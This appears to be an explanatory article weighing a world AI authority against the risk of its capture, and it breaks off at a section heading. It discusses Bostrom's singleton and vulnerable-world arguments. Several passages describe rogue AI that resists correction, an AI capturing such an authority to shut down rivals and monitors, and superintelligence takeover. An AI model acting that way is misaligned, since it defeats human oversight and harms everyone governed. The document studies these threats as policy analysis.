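# A single world authority over AI: safeguard against rogue AI or single point of capture

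## What a single world authority over AI would be

A single world authority over artificial intelligence would make decisions on AI that bind every state and have the means to enforce them. No such authority exists. The United Nations, the closest the world has come to a common government, mostly advises its members and encourages them to cooperate. National governments, a few standards organizations and the companies that build AI now hold the powers that a world authority would have.

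The dispute over whether to create such a body concerns two dangers. Some writers most fear an AI system that escapes human control. It could come from any country with enough computing power, the damage would not stop at that country's border, and a government that restrains its own developers has no assurance that its rivals will do the same. These writers argue that only an authority with worldwide reach could reliably prevent this. Critics answer that the authority would be a single target, because an AI that took it over would control everything it governs, and there might be nobody left outside strong enough to take it back. The two fears are compatible, so much depends on exactly what the authority could do.

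### Rogue AI, capture and paralysis

A rogue AI is an AI system that pursues aims its developers and overseers did not authorize and that resists correction. Policy documents mostly use a broader term, "loss of control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines this as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes between people passively ceding control and AI systems actively undermining controls in pursuit of their own goals. Only the second is rogue AI. An authority set up to catch rogue AI could miss passive loss of control entirely, because people can cede control without anyone breaking a rule.

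According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, loss of control requires an AI system with the capability to undermine human control, a propensity to use that capability harmfully, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. The report found early signs of the relevant capabilities in current systems, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in August, cites evidence that current systems do use their limited control-undermining capabilities in certain scenarios, though this falls some way short of showing that they could cause a full loss of control. It also raises the possibility that people might deliberately release a highly autonomous system, so an authority meant to guard against rogue AI would have to monitor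 people as well as AI systems.

Capture means gaining lasting control over what an institution does, openly or in secret, while its formal powers stay in place. For example, a builder might capture a town planning board by lending money to every member. The board would still meet and its permits would still bind everyone in town, but the builder would decide who gets one. Paralysis, a lesser form of interference, means stopping an institution from acting without gaining the use of its powers. If the builder instead buried the board in lawsuits until it could not rule on anything, he could no longer use it to block a competitor's project, but it could not block his either. Paralysing the authority would be enough for a rogue AI that only needs to be left alone while it gathers resources, but one that plans to turn the authority's powers on others would have to capture it.

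A single point of failure is a part whose failure brings down the whole system because nothing else can do its work or correct it. An island's only bridge is a single point of failure if there is no ferry. A planning board, even a corrupt one, is not a single point of failure if a court can overturn its permits. The case against a world authority therefore depends on showing both that an AI could capture the authority and that nothing outside it could then correct the problem.

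A world authority is sometimes confused with unified command, which is one chain of decision that directs all the forces or systems acting against a threat, as when one fire chief directs crews from five counties against the same blaze. A world authority doesn't need unified command, because it could issue binding orders and leave each state's police to carry them out. Unified command also doesn't require a common government, since the five counties can accept one fire chief for a week and still govern themselves.

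### Bostrom's singleton

The most general version of the idea is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "singleton", which he defines in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

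The power to prevent threats is a very strong condition. On Bostrom's account, a government of the whole Earth would fail it if independent space colonies or alien civilizations were within reach. Something is a singleton if no rival can challenge it, whether or not it has a title or a seat of government.

The concept of a singleton is wider than world government. A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship could be a singleton, but so could a superintelligent machine, meaning one far more intelligent than any human, if it were powerful enough that no other entity could threaten its existence or thwart its plans. Bostrom imagines that such a machine might be almost undetectable in daily life, enforcing a few background conditions such as basic security and otherwise leaving people to themselves.

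Bostrom's strangest example is a moral code, with no ruler behind it, that tells its followers to favor other followers. Once enough people follow the code and can identify and penalize those who don't, joining is in the holdouts' self-interest, so the code could spread to everyone. If it is also prescriptive enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behavior at the level of world society, Bostrom counts the result as a singleton. He also counts a world in which all advanced cultures come to share fundamentally the same values. Pablo, who created the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the term, paraphrases the common requirement as humanity behaving roughly like a coherent agent.

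A singleton could still contain an enormous variety of agents who disagree and pursue their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants could elect its leaders. Bostrom adds that it would not necessarily be rigid, inefficient or prone to micromanagement just because large human bureaucracies often are.

What all singletons share, and what makes the concept useful in his view, is the ability to solve global coordination problems. These are situations in which everyone would do better if everyone held back, yet each party has reason not to hold back alone. Bostrom lists four that a singleton could prevent:

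- Arms races in weapons powerful enough to cause enormous destruction or extinction. Such races are costly even if no war follows.
- A race to colonize space that burns up resources all of humanity might have shared. The economist Robin Hanson has a model that predicts this outcome in the absence of a singleton.
- Extreme inequality, where one state, elite group or individual gains a decisive technological lead, for instance through superintelligence, and uses it to harm everyone else or to take an enormous share of resources.
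- Evolutionary pressures that lead somewhere dreadful. A singleton could deliberately change which traits and behaviors succeed.

The arms race and the runaway leader are the problems that apply most directly to AI. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) describe a similar arms race problem. States may be unwilling to regulate AI adequately because its rapid development brings large geopolitical benefits, and opponents of regulation already appeal to national competitiveness. As for the runaway leader, Bostrom notes that the group that pulls ahead might itself become the singleton. He answers that a singleton created beforehand could have distributed the benefits more fairly, so the choice is whether to design a singleton or end up with an unplanned one.

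Bostrom's argument is conditional and hedged. He writes that such problems "may be unsolvable" in a world with many independent agencies at the top, which allows that treaties or a handful of states acting together might solve some of them. He also grants that a singleton could add layers of bureaucracy, that creating one by force could be dangerous, and that a bad one would ruin a whole civilization.

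He thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form, which is a separate question from whether one would be good. His main reason is the historical trend from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and now international organizations. This seems like weak support, because every earlier step left rival units in place and a singleton by definition has no rivals. He is more careful about technology. Better surveillance, lie detection and AI might make a singleton easier to establish, while cryptography might obstruct the kinds that depend on strong central control.

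### Four powers that can be centralized separately

Most real proposals about AI would create something much more limited than a singleton. They would centralize one or more of four powers: making the rules, monitoring compliance, enforcing the rules, and owning the most capable AI. A central body could hold any one of these powers while the other three stay dispersed.

Ho and colleagues divide the work more finely, into eight functions, and stress that states could split these across institutions in many ways. The functions include setting safety standards, helping states implement them, monitoring compliance, controlling inputs such as chips and data, and developing frontier AI (the most advanced systems of the day). In 2023 they found that existing institutions performed some of these functions far more than others. Several international bodies were trying to build consensus on risks,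 and the international standards organizations ISO and IEC had begun to set norms. Their only existing example of controlling inputs was the export controls that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands used to keep certain AI chips and chip-making equipment from China.

Rules alone don't commit anyone to much, though they can still spread. Ho and colleagues point out that many states that aren't full members of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, follow its standards because they see doing so as in their interest. But standard-setting is slow, and AI systems change fast.

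The mildest form of monitoring is self-reporting, which states already do for emissions under the Paris climate agreement. International organizations in aviation and shipping go further and check whether governments have adopted good rules and, in some cases, whether they apply them. A still stricter system would send inspectors to locate and enter large data centers, partly on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Each step makes agreement harder, because states fear that others will cheat and that inspectors will pass secrets to an adversary.

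Monitoring is feasible mainly because advanced AI needs so much computing power, which is difficult to hide. That advantage may not last. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a training run that filled a large data center would need a hundredth of the computing power four years later, and inspectors would have to look in far more places.

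States could enforce a world authority's rules without using force. They could refuse AI imports from countries that lack certification, much as they close their airspace to flights from countries that fail international aviation standards, or make access to chips depend on compliance. These penalties work on a country that wants to trade, but they may do little against a government that believes it is about to win an AI race. To stop such a government, the authority would need the physical means to close a facility.

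Ownership is different in kind, because an authority could own the technology without restricting what everyone else may do. Ho and colleagues sketch a mild form, an international partnership that would develop or acquire advanced AI and share access to it. They cite the Atomic Development Authority as a precedent for an international body that holds a dangerous technology, though it was only proposed, after the Second World War, and states never set it up.

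### Three test cases

Three imagined institutions show how much depends on which of these powers a body holds.

| Institution | Makes rules | Monitors | Enforces | Owns the most capable AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate without force | No, states agree on them | Yes | No | No |
| Treaty body that can shut down data centers | Yes, on AI | Yes | Yes, on AI | No |
| Sole world AI laboratory | No | No | No, others must keep rivals out | Yes |

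The inspectorate is not a singleton, because any state can expel its inspectors and it controls only its own reports. It isn't a world authority either, because it cannot enforce anything. Whoever captured it could get a hidden data center past the inspectors, make a rival fail inspection on false evidence, and read any secrets the inspectors had gathered. Those powers are worth having, but the captor could not close a single building, and governments with their own intelligence services might notice that the reports were wrong.

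A treaty body could start from an existing draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which would require each party to refrain from developing superintelligence and to prevent anyone within its borders from doing so. Only parties could own AI chips and factories that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Article I makes each state responsible for prevention. If states instead gave a common body the power to shut down data centers itself, that body would be a world authority over AI. On paper it would fall short of a singleton, because states would keep their armies, taxes and territory and could use them to defy it.

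That answer is weaker when the defiant state is a great power. To close data centers there against the government's will, a world authority would need enough strength to overcome that government, which would bring it close to having the first of Bostrom's two powers. Without that strength, its decisions would bind the strongest states only while they consent. Advocates of a world authority have to choose how strong to make it, and that choice affects how much power there would be to capture.

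A captor of the treaty body could enforce the rules selectively, shutting down competing systems, including any that might detect or resist it, and exempting its own. It would not gain an army or an advanced AI, though it might have time to build an advanced AI while its rivals' data centers were shut down. It would gain less by paralyzing the body than by controlling it. If every state still had its own duty to prevent superintelligence, as in the draft, national authorities could keep enforcing the ban after the central body stopped working.

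The sole laboratory cannot remain the only one unless somebody else forbids, detects and stops all competing work. A monopoly on ownership therefore requires the other three powers as well, even though the laboratory itself governs nobody and so looks the most harmless of the three. With AI of moderate ability it is just a research institute, but with a decisive lead it could become a singleton because, as Bostrom observes, an agency in that position could use its technological superiority to keep others from catching up.

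Whoever captured the authority would gain the technology itself and would not need to work through the institution's formal powers. *Existential Risks* (2002), an earlier paper by Bostrom, describes how a small group that controls the first superintelligence and can select its goals could form a world government. If the superintelligence arises suddenly and is powerful enough to take over the world, the future may then reflect only the idiosyncratic values of its owners or designers. The paper also lists the possibility that a badly programmed superintelligence takes over and carries out the faulty goals its makers gave it, in which case the captor would be the AI itself.

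## The vulnerable world argument for surveillance and global governance

Bostrom's earlier papers described what a singleton could do and how one might form. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he says he thinks humanity probably could not survive some inventions without far stronger government than it has now. General protection against such inventions would require policing that could stop almost any forbidden act in advance, and an authority that could make every state comply. The argument covers technology in general, from bombs and germs to greenhouse gases, and AI is only one example.

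### The urn and the easy nukes

Bostrom compares human inventiveness to drawing balls from a giant urn, with no way to put them back. Each ball is a possible technology, a term he uses broadly to include scientific ideas, institutional designs and ideologies. White balls are beneficial, and gray ones are moderately harmful or have mixed effects. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

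His main example starts from the real history of nuclear weapons. On 12 September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Physicists later found that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. That difficulty, along with treaties and nonproliferation efforts, has kept the number of nuclear-armed states at nine.

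Suppose that passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass had been enough to set off a nuclear explosion. Szilard would want to keep this secret, but other physicists would be bound to think of it too. If he asked them to stop publishing but gave no reason, few would listen, and if he gave the reason, he would spread the secret. He might reach President Roosevelt through Einstein, as he really did, and Roosevelt might even close every university physics department. The physicists who had worked there would then try to guess the reason, and some would guess right. Scientists abroad would discover the method on their own.

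After a few cities were destroyed, governments would probably start confiscating glass and batteries, but not metal, because civilization can't do without it. They would pay informants, raid homes and perhaps execute people on the spot for possession. Bostrom calls this the optimistic version. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can build another bomb. On his walk, Szilard had no way of knowing whether nuclear weapons would be this easy to make.

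### What the hypothesis claims

Loosely put, the vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. Bostrom's exact version is conditional. If technological development continues, humanity will at some point reach capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilization has sufficiently left what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features:

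- Limited preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes.
- Limited global governance. There is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where vital security interests are at stake.
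- Diverse motives. Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

"Devastation" means any event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 percent that lasts over a decade. Fifteen percent of today's population of about eight billion is 1.2 billion people. As a share of population, that is more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the Spanish flu. World GDP fell by an estimated 15 percent or less in the Great Depression and mostly recovered within a few years.

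Bostrom deliberately set the threshold well short of extinction. He wanted it to mark the point at which the consequences of continuing as we are would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic change. He thinks even people who deeply distrust government surveillance would accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region.

He does not number the steps of his argument, but it runs roughly like this:

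1. If technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make devastation extremely likely for as long as the semi-anarchic default condition lasts.
2. Stopping technological development altogether is unrealistic, and would be a catastrophe in its own right.
3. Changing people's motives, or adopting measures aimed at particular dangers, would protect against some black balls but not black balls in general.
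4. Extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance, taken together, would protect against most of them.
5. Both take years to build, and a black ball might give only days of warning.
6. There is therefore a reason to strengthen both, and it is about as strong as the hypothesis is probable.

### Four kinds of vulnerability

Which remedy works depends on how the technology does its damage, and Bostrom distinguishes four ways.

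A Type-1 vulnerability, or "easy nukes", exists when individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction. The easier such destruction is to cause, the less destructive each act has to be to threaten civilization. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive. If the same group could spend that year making a germ that kills billions from a single release, civilization would probably fall within a few years. Several hundred people acting independently could also destroy civilization if each destroyed one city.

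In a Type-2a vulnerability, or "safe first strike", a few powerful actors have a strong incentive to do something terrible. During the Cold War, each superpower could expect the other's missile submarines to survive an attack and retaliate. Bostrom imagines a world in which submarines were easy to track, nuclear weapons were easier to destroy on the ground, and nobody could detect a launch in time. Whoever fired first would then have suffered relatively little damage, and both sides would have known it. He mentions a race to build superintelligence as a possible real case, because a leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone more reckless. Whether the whole argument applies to AI is a further question.

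Type-2b, "worse global warming", involves a great many people who each do a little harm. If the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it is, ordinary driving, farming and manufacturing might have warmed the planet by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius instead of about 3.

In a Type-0 vulnerability, a technology has a hidden flaw, and people would go ahead with it even if they were well coordinated, meant no harm and were not racing. The nearest real event is the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. The scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, but got 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute. Twelve years earlier, Manhattan Project scientists had worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and had calculated that it would not. Bostrom observes that it was lucky the mistake was in the Castle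 Bravo calculation and not the one about the atmosphere.

### Is there a black ball at all?

Bostrom leaves his first premise, the vulnerable world hypothesis, open. He says that showing it to be true is not a main purpose of the paper, but that it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

Robin Hanson questioned this point before the final version came out, in a reply also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018). He granted that Bostrom never claims the world is actually vulnerable. But many people in the technology industry were warning that small groups could do more and more damage with guns, germs, planes or computer hacking, and Hanson had yet to see a data series showing such a trend for any of these. He cited the writer Kevin Kelly, who asserted in 2012 that a person working alone can kill no more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also cited Anders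 Sandberg, whom Bostrom thanks for comments on the paper. Sandberg had found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do. His index of weapon lethality rises faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but the AK-47 rifle and the nuclear bomb are about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams.

Lethality per dollar is an odd measure for this purpose because, as a reader pointed out beneath the post, thieves don't pay what a weapon cost to build. The absence of a trend is more interesting, but it does little to refute the hypothesis, which is about whether a certain kind of invention exists. In the world of easy nukes, a graph of the damage done by small actors would have stayed flat until the glass technique became public.

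That defense makes the hypothesis hard to test, because if a flat graph is no evidence against a black ball, it is difficult to say what would be. A long run of harmless inventions suggests that black balls are rare, but it cannot rule out one still in the urn. The probability of the hypothesis is therefore close to a guess, and the reason Bostrom draws from it is only as strong as that probability. Hanson raises a related worry with the legal saying "bad cases make bad law". Extreme and unlikely scenarios that call for less government are about as easy to imagine as ones that call for more, and weighing them against each other may be very hard.

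The number of people who would use a black ball is also in dispute. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an apocalyptic residual that no punishment could deter, which would be at least 8,000 people in a population of eight billion. He expects some to act from hatred or delusion, some as part of an extortion plot, and some just to see what would happen. He also thinks the first attack would give many more people the idea.

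Skeptics reply that this lumps together people who have little in common. Governments can sometimes bargain with a group that kills for a political aim, because it may settle for part of what it wants. People who want mass death for its own sake are much rarer and probably worse organized, and they would also need the skill and the materials. Terrible acts already look fairly easy to commit yet seldom happen, so either they are harder than they look, or the people who want to commit them are less competent, or existing safeguards work better than pessimists believe.

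Bostrom answers that Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult, and Al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them, and that lack of skill stops mattering if a technology is easy enough. The second answer seems right for a technology like the glass-and-battery bomb, which a would-be killer could make without colleagues or training. It is much weaker for a technology that takes a competent team a year, because the danger then depends on how many competent teams would want to use it, and there is little evidence of that beyond the two examples.

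### Measures that would protect against some black balls

The danger depends on continued technological development and on all three features of the semi-anarchic condition, so there are four ways to reduce it. Bostrom argues that two of them, restricting technology and changing motives, hold only limited promise.

A general halt to technology would require nearly all inventive activity to stop everywhere. Bostrom thinks this is hardly realistic, and he counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe anyway. He does favor slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which he calls differential technological development. For example, he would discourage research on using lasers to enrich uranium, because slightly cheaper nuclear power isn't worth making nuclear weapons easier to build. Such a policy gains time, but it doesn't help for long if the protective technology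 is much harder to develop than the destructive one, or if attackers still have the advantage when both are mature.

Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, thinks Bostrom gives up on this too early. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, he objects that the urn makes invention look random, when technologies depend on one another in ways that researchers could chart. He proposes a map of possible technologies, like the "tech trees" in strategy games, so that people could find the black balls and leave them in the urn. He compares this to repairing a car "in general", which looks hopeless to someone who doesn't know what the parts do but is routine for a mechanic with a good mental picture of them.

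The mechanic, however, works on a machine that other people have already designed and built. Ćirković admits that maps on the scale he has in mind are far off, but he cites work on forecasting particular technologies, such as those in aerospace, and thinks the burden of proof is on anyone who calls the full map impossible. A good map would also be dangerous to own, because it would show where the black balls are. Bostrom notes that research into risks can increase them by producing hazardous information, a difficulty Szilard also faced when he tried to warn his colleagues.

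Changing people's motives may do little to prevent catastrophe from easy nukes, because a very small number of destructive people may be enough to cause it. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual, the pool of people willing to cause such destruction, would reduce the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 percent. Nobody knows how many willing destroyers a given black ball would require. Suppose the number could be anything from 1 to 10^k, with each power of ten equally likely. Halving the pool lowers it by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3 of a power of ten, so the chance that the pool is large enough falls by 0.3/k. That is a drop of 10 percentage points if the uncertainty spans three powers of ten, and 5 if it spans six.

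The same kind of reasoning applies when many people each do slight harm. In one example, an action saves each person who takes it some share of their yearly income, but devastates civilization if half the world takes it. Bostrom guesses that a saving of less than 1 percent might tempt half of humanity. If people became altruistic enough that it took 2 percent, that would avert catastrophe only if the saving were between 1 and 2 percent. He is more hopeful that a change in attitudes could help when the danger is a few states tempted by a safe first strike. If rival nuclear powers felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do, a first-strike advantage would matter far less.

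Ćirković would still work on motives, and suggests that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of destructive people. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If he is right, oppressive surveillance could enlarge the group it is meant to catch, which would then seem to justify more surveillance. That would be a serious problem for Bostrom, but Ćirković's main example is fictional, and he gives no estimate of how many real mass murderers have such a history. He offers both proposals as additions to Bostrom's framework, and accepts that in an unlucky enough world something like total surveillance might be necessary.

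That leaves measures aimed at particular dangers. Secrecy fails once somebody else makes the discovery. Controls on materials worked fairly well for plutonium but would be useless if a bomb could be made from something as common as glass. The threat of punishment doesn't deter people who are willing to die. More caution in the laboratory could prevent a Type-0 accident, but only if less cautious people don't follow close behind.

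Protective technology is the most promising alternative, and critics of the argument often cite vaccines, better masks and stronger buildings. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a survey of strategies and open research questions, treats faster development of defenses as one hope for a world in which governments regulate AI lightly, but notes that the defenses would have to work in every relevant domain. Bostrom's definitions partly answer the objection. A germ that cheap masks could stop would not make devastation extremely likely, so it would not be a black ball, and a period of vulnerability ends when protection becomes affordable. But the definitions leave open how often protection will arrive before the threat does. If it nearly always does, the hypothesis could be false, or true only for short periods, and universal surveillance would be a very expensive precaution.

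### The High-tech Panopticon

The two gaps in government remain. For easy nukes, the important gap is in preventive policing. To close it, states would have to watch people closely enough to intercept anyone who begins to prepare an act of mass destruction. Bostrom describes an extreme version, the "High-tech Panopticon", named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could see into every cell.

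In Bostrom's scenario, everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can talk to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only where other sensors cover the space, as they would in most buildings and vehicles. Encrypting messages would not keep them private, because the cameras could see what people type and what is on their screens. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names as a reminder of the other uses such a system could have.

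Software would blur intimate body parts and could withhold faces and names until an investigation needed them. AI and human overseers would monitor everything the officers do, to prevent abuse, but Bostrom doesn't say who would choose the overseers or watch them. He stresses that the details are only illustrations. In one variant, the AI would send an anonymized feed to 100 randomly chosen citizens, and the authorities would see it only if at least 10 of them voted for further investigation. In a milder one, only people on a long list of "individuals of heightened concern" would wear the tags.

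Bostrom sees two ways such a system could become politically possible. Surveillance might expand gradually because each step is convenient, until full coverage is only a small step further. Or a disaster might frighten states into a crash program. He expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter, which would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners if there were 8,000 plotters. Without such a disaster, the will to act might never appear.

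### Checking the cost

Bostrom argues that the system may soon be affordable. He writes that if the cost fell to around US$140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 percent of world GDP. This is true only if world GDP per person is above $14,000.

When the paper came out in 2019, world GDP per head was above or below $14,000 depending on how it was measured. The world had about 7.7 billion people, so the bill would have been nearly $1.1 trillion. At market exchange rates, world GDP was roughly $88 trillion, or about $11,400 per head, and the bill would have been 1.2 percent of it. At purchasing power parity, which adjusts for a dollar buying more in poor countries, world GDP was around $135 trillion, or about $17,500 per head, and the bill would have been 0.8 percent. The claim that the bill would be less than 1 percent of world GDP was therefore right at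 purchasing power parity and slightly wrong at market rates. Growth and inflation have since raised the market figure to around $14,000 per head, so the claim is now roughly borderline on that measure.

Market rates are the better guide for tags and data centers, since chips and cameras cost about the same everywhere. Purchasing power parity suits the wages of officers and police, whom each country would hire locally. The distribution of the cost matters much more to the argument than the difference between 0.8 and 1.2 percent. A cost of $140 per head is 14 percent of GDP in a country that produces $1,000 per head, but less than 0.2 percent in one that produces $80,000. A system that has to cover everyone would need rich countries to pay for poor ones.

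It is unclear whether $140 is a realistic price. Bostrom offers no itemized estimate, but he points to the falling costs of cameras, data transmission, storage and computing, and to advances in AI. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) likewise reports that AI brings a "dramatic reduction" in the cost and labor of surveillance at scale. Human monitoring looks cheap once machines do the first sorting. Suppose one wearer in a hundred set off a false alarm each day and each alarm took an officer ten minutes. For eight billion wearers, that is about 13 million hours a day, or some 1.7 million officers on eight-hour shifts. At $20,000 a year each, they would cost around $4 per wearer. The data would be a bigger burden. A single video stream at one megabit per second produces about 4 terabytes per person per year, and the tag has several cameras.

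Bostrom adds that at $140 the system would plausibly save money overall, because it could nearly eliminate many forms of crime and reduce spending on police, courts and prisons. That saving depends on the system working as advertised. The estimate also leaves out the loss of privacy, which most people wearing the tags would consider a harm.

### Whether the surveillance would work

The harder question is how reliable the system must be, which depends on how destructive the technology is. Suppose each of the 8,000 people in the apocalyptic residual tries once. If each could destroy one city, a system that stopped 99 percent of them would still lose 80 cities. That would be horrible, but civilization might survive. If any one of them could destroy civilization, even a system that stopped 99.99 percent would let through an average of 0.8 attacks, which means about an even chance, or worse, that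 civilization ends.

False alarms are a separate problem. A system that wrongly flagged only one wearer in 10,000 each day would still produce 800,000 false alarms, and almost none of the people flagged would be plotting anything. In the Panopticon most of these alarms would end with a short conversation, so the harm would be tolerable if officers behaved well. But people who know that an odd hobby may lead an officer to question them through their collar will probably give up the hobby. Bostrom concedes that people might become more guarded and conventional, and that those with unpopular beliefs could lose the protection of anonymity.

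Critics also argue that image classifiers are easy to fool and that determined attackers would study this one closely. People bent on harm would have a strong incentive to apply for jobs as freedom officers. A system that seems to work might also lead governments to neglect emergency planning, so a single failure would do more damage than it would today.

Bostrom's claim is more modest than these objections suggest. He says the feasibility of surveillance depends on how long the preparations take, how visible they are, and whether observers can tell them apart from innocent behavior. He thinks states using existing technology to the full could stabilize a "considerable chunk" of the Type-1 range. That seems fair for a bomb assembled from recognizable parts, but cameras may not detect a forbidden act that looks just like ordinary laboratory work or typing. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*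 still lists as an open research question the conditions under which such surveillance could work.

### Why states would have to answer to someone

Perfect policing at home would not prevent a safe first strike, because the state itself would be the attacker. It could even make matters worse. Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments that were very good at collecting taxes, conscripting soldiers and spreading propaganda.

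Bostrom writes that the solution becomes "trivial" with effective global governance: forbid every state to use the technology destructively. A global institution could order all nuclear weapons dismantled and send in inspectors, or keep its own arsenal against any state that tried to defy the ban. Global governance would also be necessary for easy nukes, because a single state that declined to police its citizens would endanger everyone else. Bostrom compares such a state to a failed state that harbors pirates, even if it declined for the admirable reason that its constitution protects privacy.

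Each state could therefore run its own surveillance, while the world authority would set the requirement and compel the states that refuse. The authority would not need to manage trade, education, or anything else unrelated to devastation. Bostrom says the argument could in theory be satisfied without a new institution, if one superpower became so dominant that it could impose a solution on the rest of the world in an emergency. The argument does not require that power to be legitimate, which many readers will find the most alarming thing about it.

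The word "trivial" has attracted criticism because governments don't always use the power they have. They already have full authority over fuel and farm subsidies within their borders, and many go on paying for environmental damage because the recipients are well organized. A world government could have the same weakness on a larger scale, and might build dangerous weapons itself to stay in charge. Bostrom can reply that by effective governance he means a body that does solve these problems. That makes the premise true mostly by definition, and the hard question is then how anyone would create such a body and keep it effective. He himself lists bureaucratic sclerosis, drift away from the public interest and capture by a bad ideology among the dangers.

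Even together, the two capacities would do little to prevent Type-0 accidents. If everyone believes an experiment is safe, there is no crime to intercept and no dispute to settle. A world authority could require more safety checks, but it could also approve the fatal experiment. Bostrom claims only that the combination would handle "most vulnerabilities".

### Whether to wait for the danger to appear

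Bostrom doubts that the world would react in time if it waited until a black ball was in sight. During the Cold War, all sides accepted that nuclear annihilation was a real threat, and humanity spent well over ten trillion dollars on the weapons, yet decades of negotiation brought only limited disarmament. He acknowledges that countries did better with the ozone layer, which they protected through the Montreal Protocol.

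A biological black ball might leave much less time to respond. If a laboratory published a paper and a blogger explained how anybody could use the result to kill millions, intense social control would have to begin within days or even hours. Nobody could set up worldwide surveillance that fast, so Bostrom considers building the system in advance and leaving most of it switched off, although he accepts that this has its own dangers.

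The argument from timing is strongest for the rare black-ball technology that gives no warning. But every country would bear the burdens of preparing right away, whether or not such a technology exists. Anyone who thinks the hypothesis improbable has good reason to wait. So does anyone who expects a warning, although the warning itself could be terrible, such as the loss of one city before hundreds more.

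### A reason in favor, without a verdict

Bostrom calls his conclusion a pro tanto reason, meaning one that other reasons can outweigh. He writes that he has not settled whether stronger surveillance and global governance would be desirable all things considered.

Many readers have still taken him for an advocate. In April 2019, after he presented the idea at a TED conference in Vancouver, the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell ran a report headlined *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor* (2019). He told the paper that his article "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance", and the report also quotes him as conceding "huge downsides and indeed massive risks". He is partly responsible for the confusion, because he states flatly in the summary of policy implications at the start of the article that a general capacity to deal with some black balls would need ubiquitous,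 real-time, worldwide surveillance. A reader who stops there will miss the qualifications.

Bostrom says almost nothing about the potential downsides of strong government, partly because he considers them well known. Hanson objects, more convincingly than the headline writers, that anyone who looks for new benefits of strong government in future conditions should look just as hard for new dangers, because there may be some we don't yet know about.

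Suppose, for illustration, that the vulnerable world hypothesis has a 10 percent chance of being true, and that surveillance and global governance would prevent devastation in half of the cases where it is. They would then reduce the risk of devastation by at most 5 percentage points. If they also raised the chance of a permanent worldwide tyranny by 6 percentage points, and such a tyranny would be at least as bad as the devastation, the world would be better off without them. Nobody knows the real figures. People who broadly accept Bostrom's reasoning can still disagree about whether to adopt these measures, either because they estimate the risks differently or because they disagree about how bad it would be to live under such a tyranny.

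Bostrom recommends starting with much smaller steps, mostly in biotechnology. Laboratories could screen and monitor staff who handle dangerous material, and a few closely watched companies could make DNA to order, so customers would not need their own synthesis machines. He warns that such measures cover only some of the possible black balls and might work only for a time.

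## Proposals for a world authority and how each would stop rogue AI

Bostrom's argument is mostly about dangerous people, and its main remedy is to watch them. It needs some changes before it applies to AI, because the most likely offenders would be a few large developers who mean no harm, and the system they build might do the damage without anyone directing it.

### What kind of vulnerability AI would be

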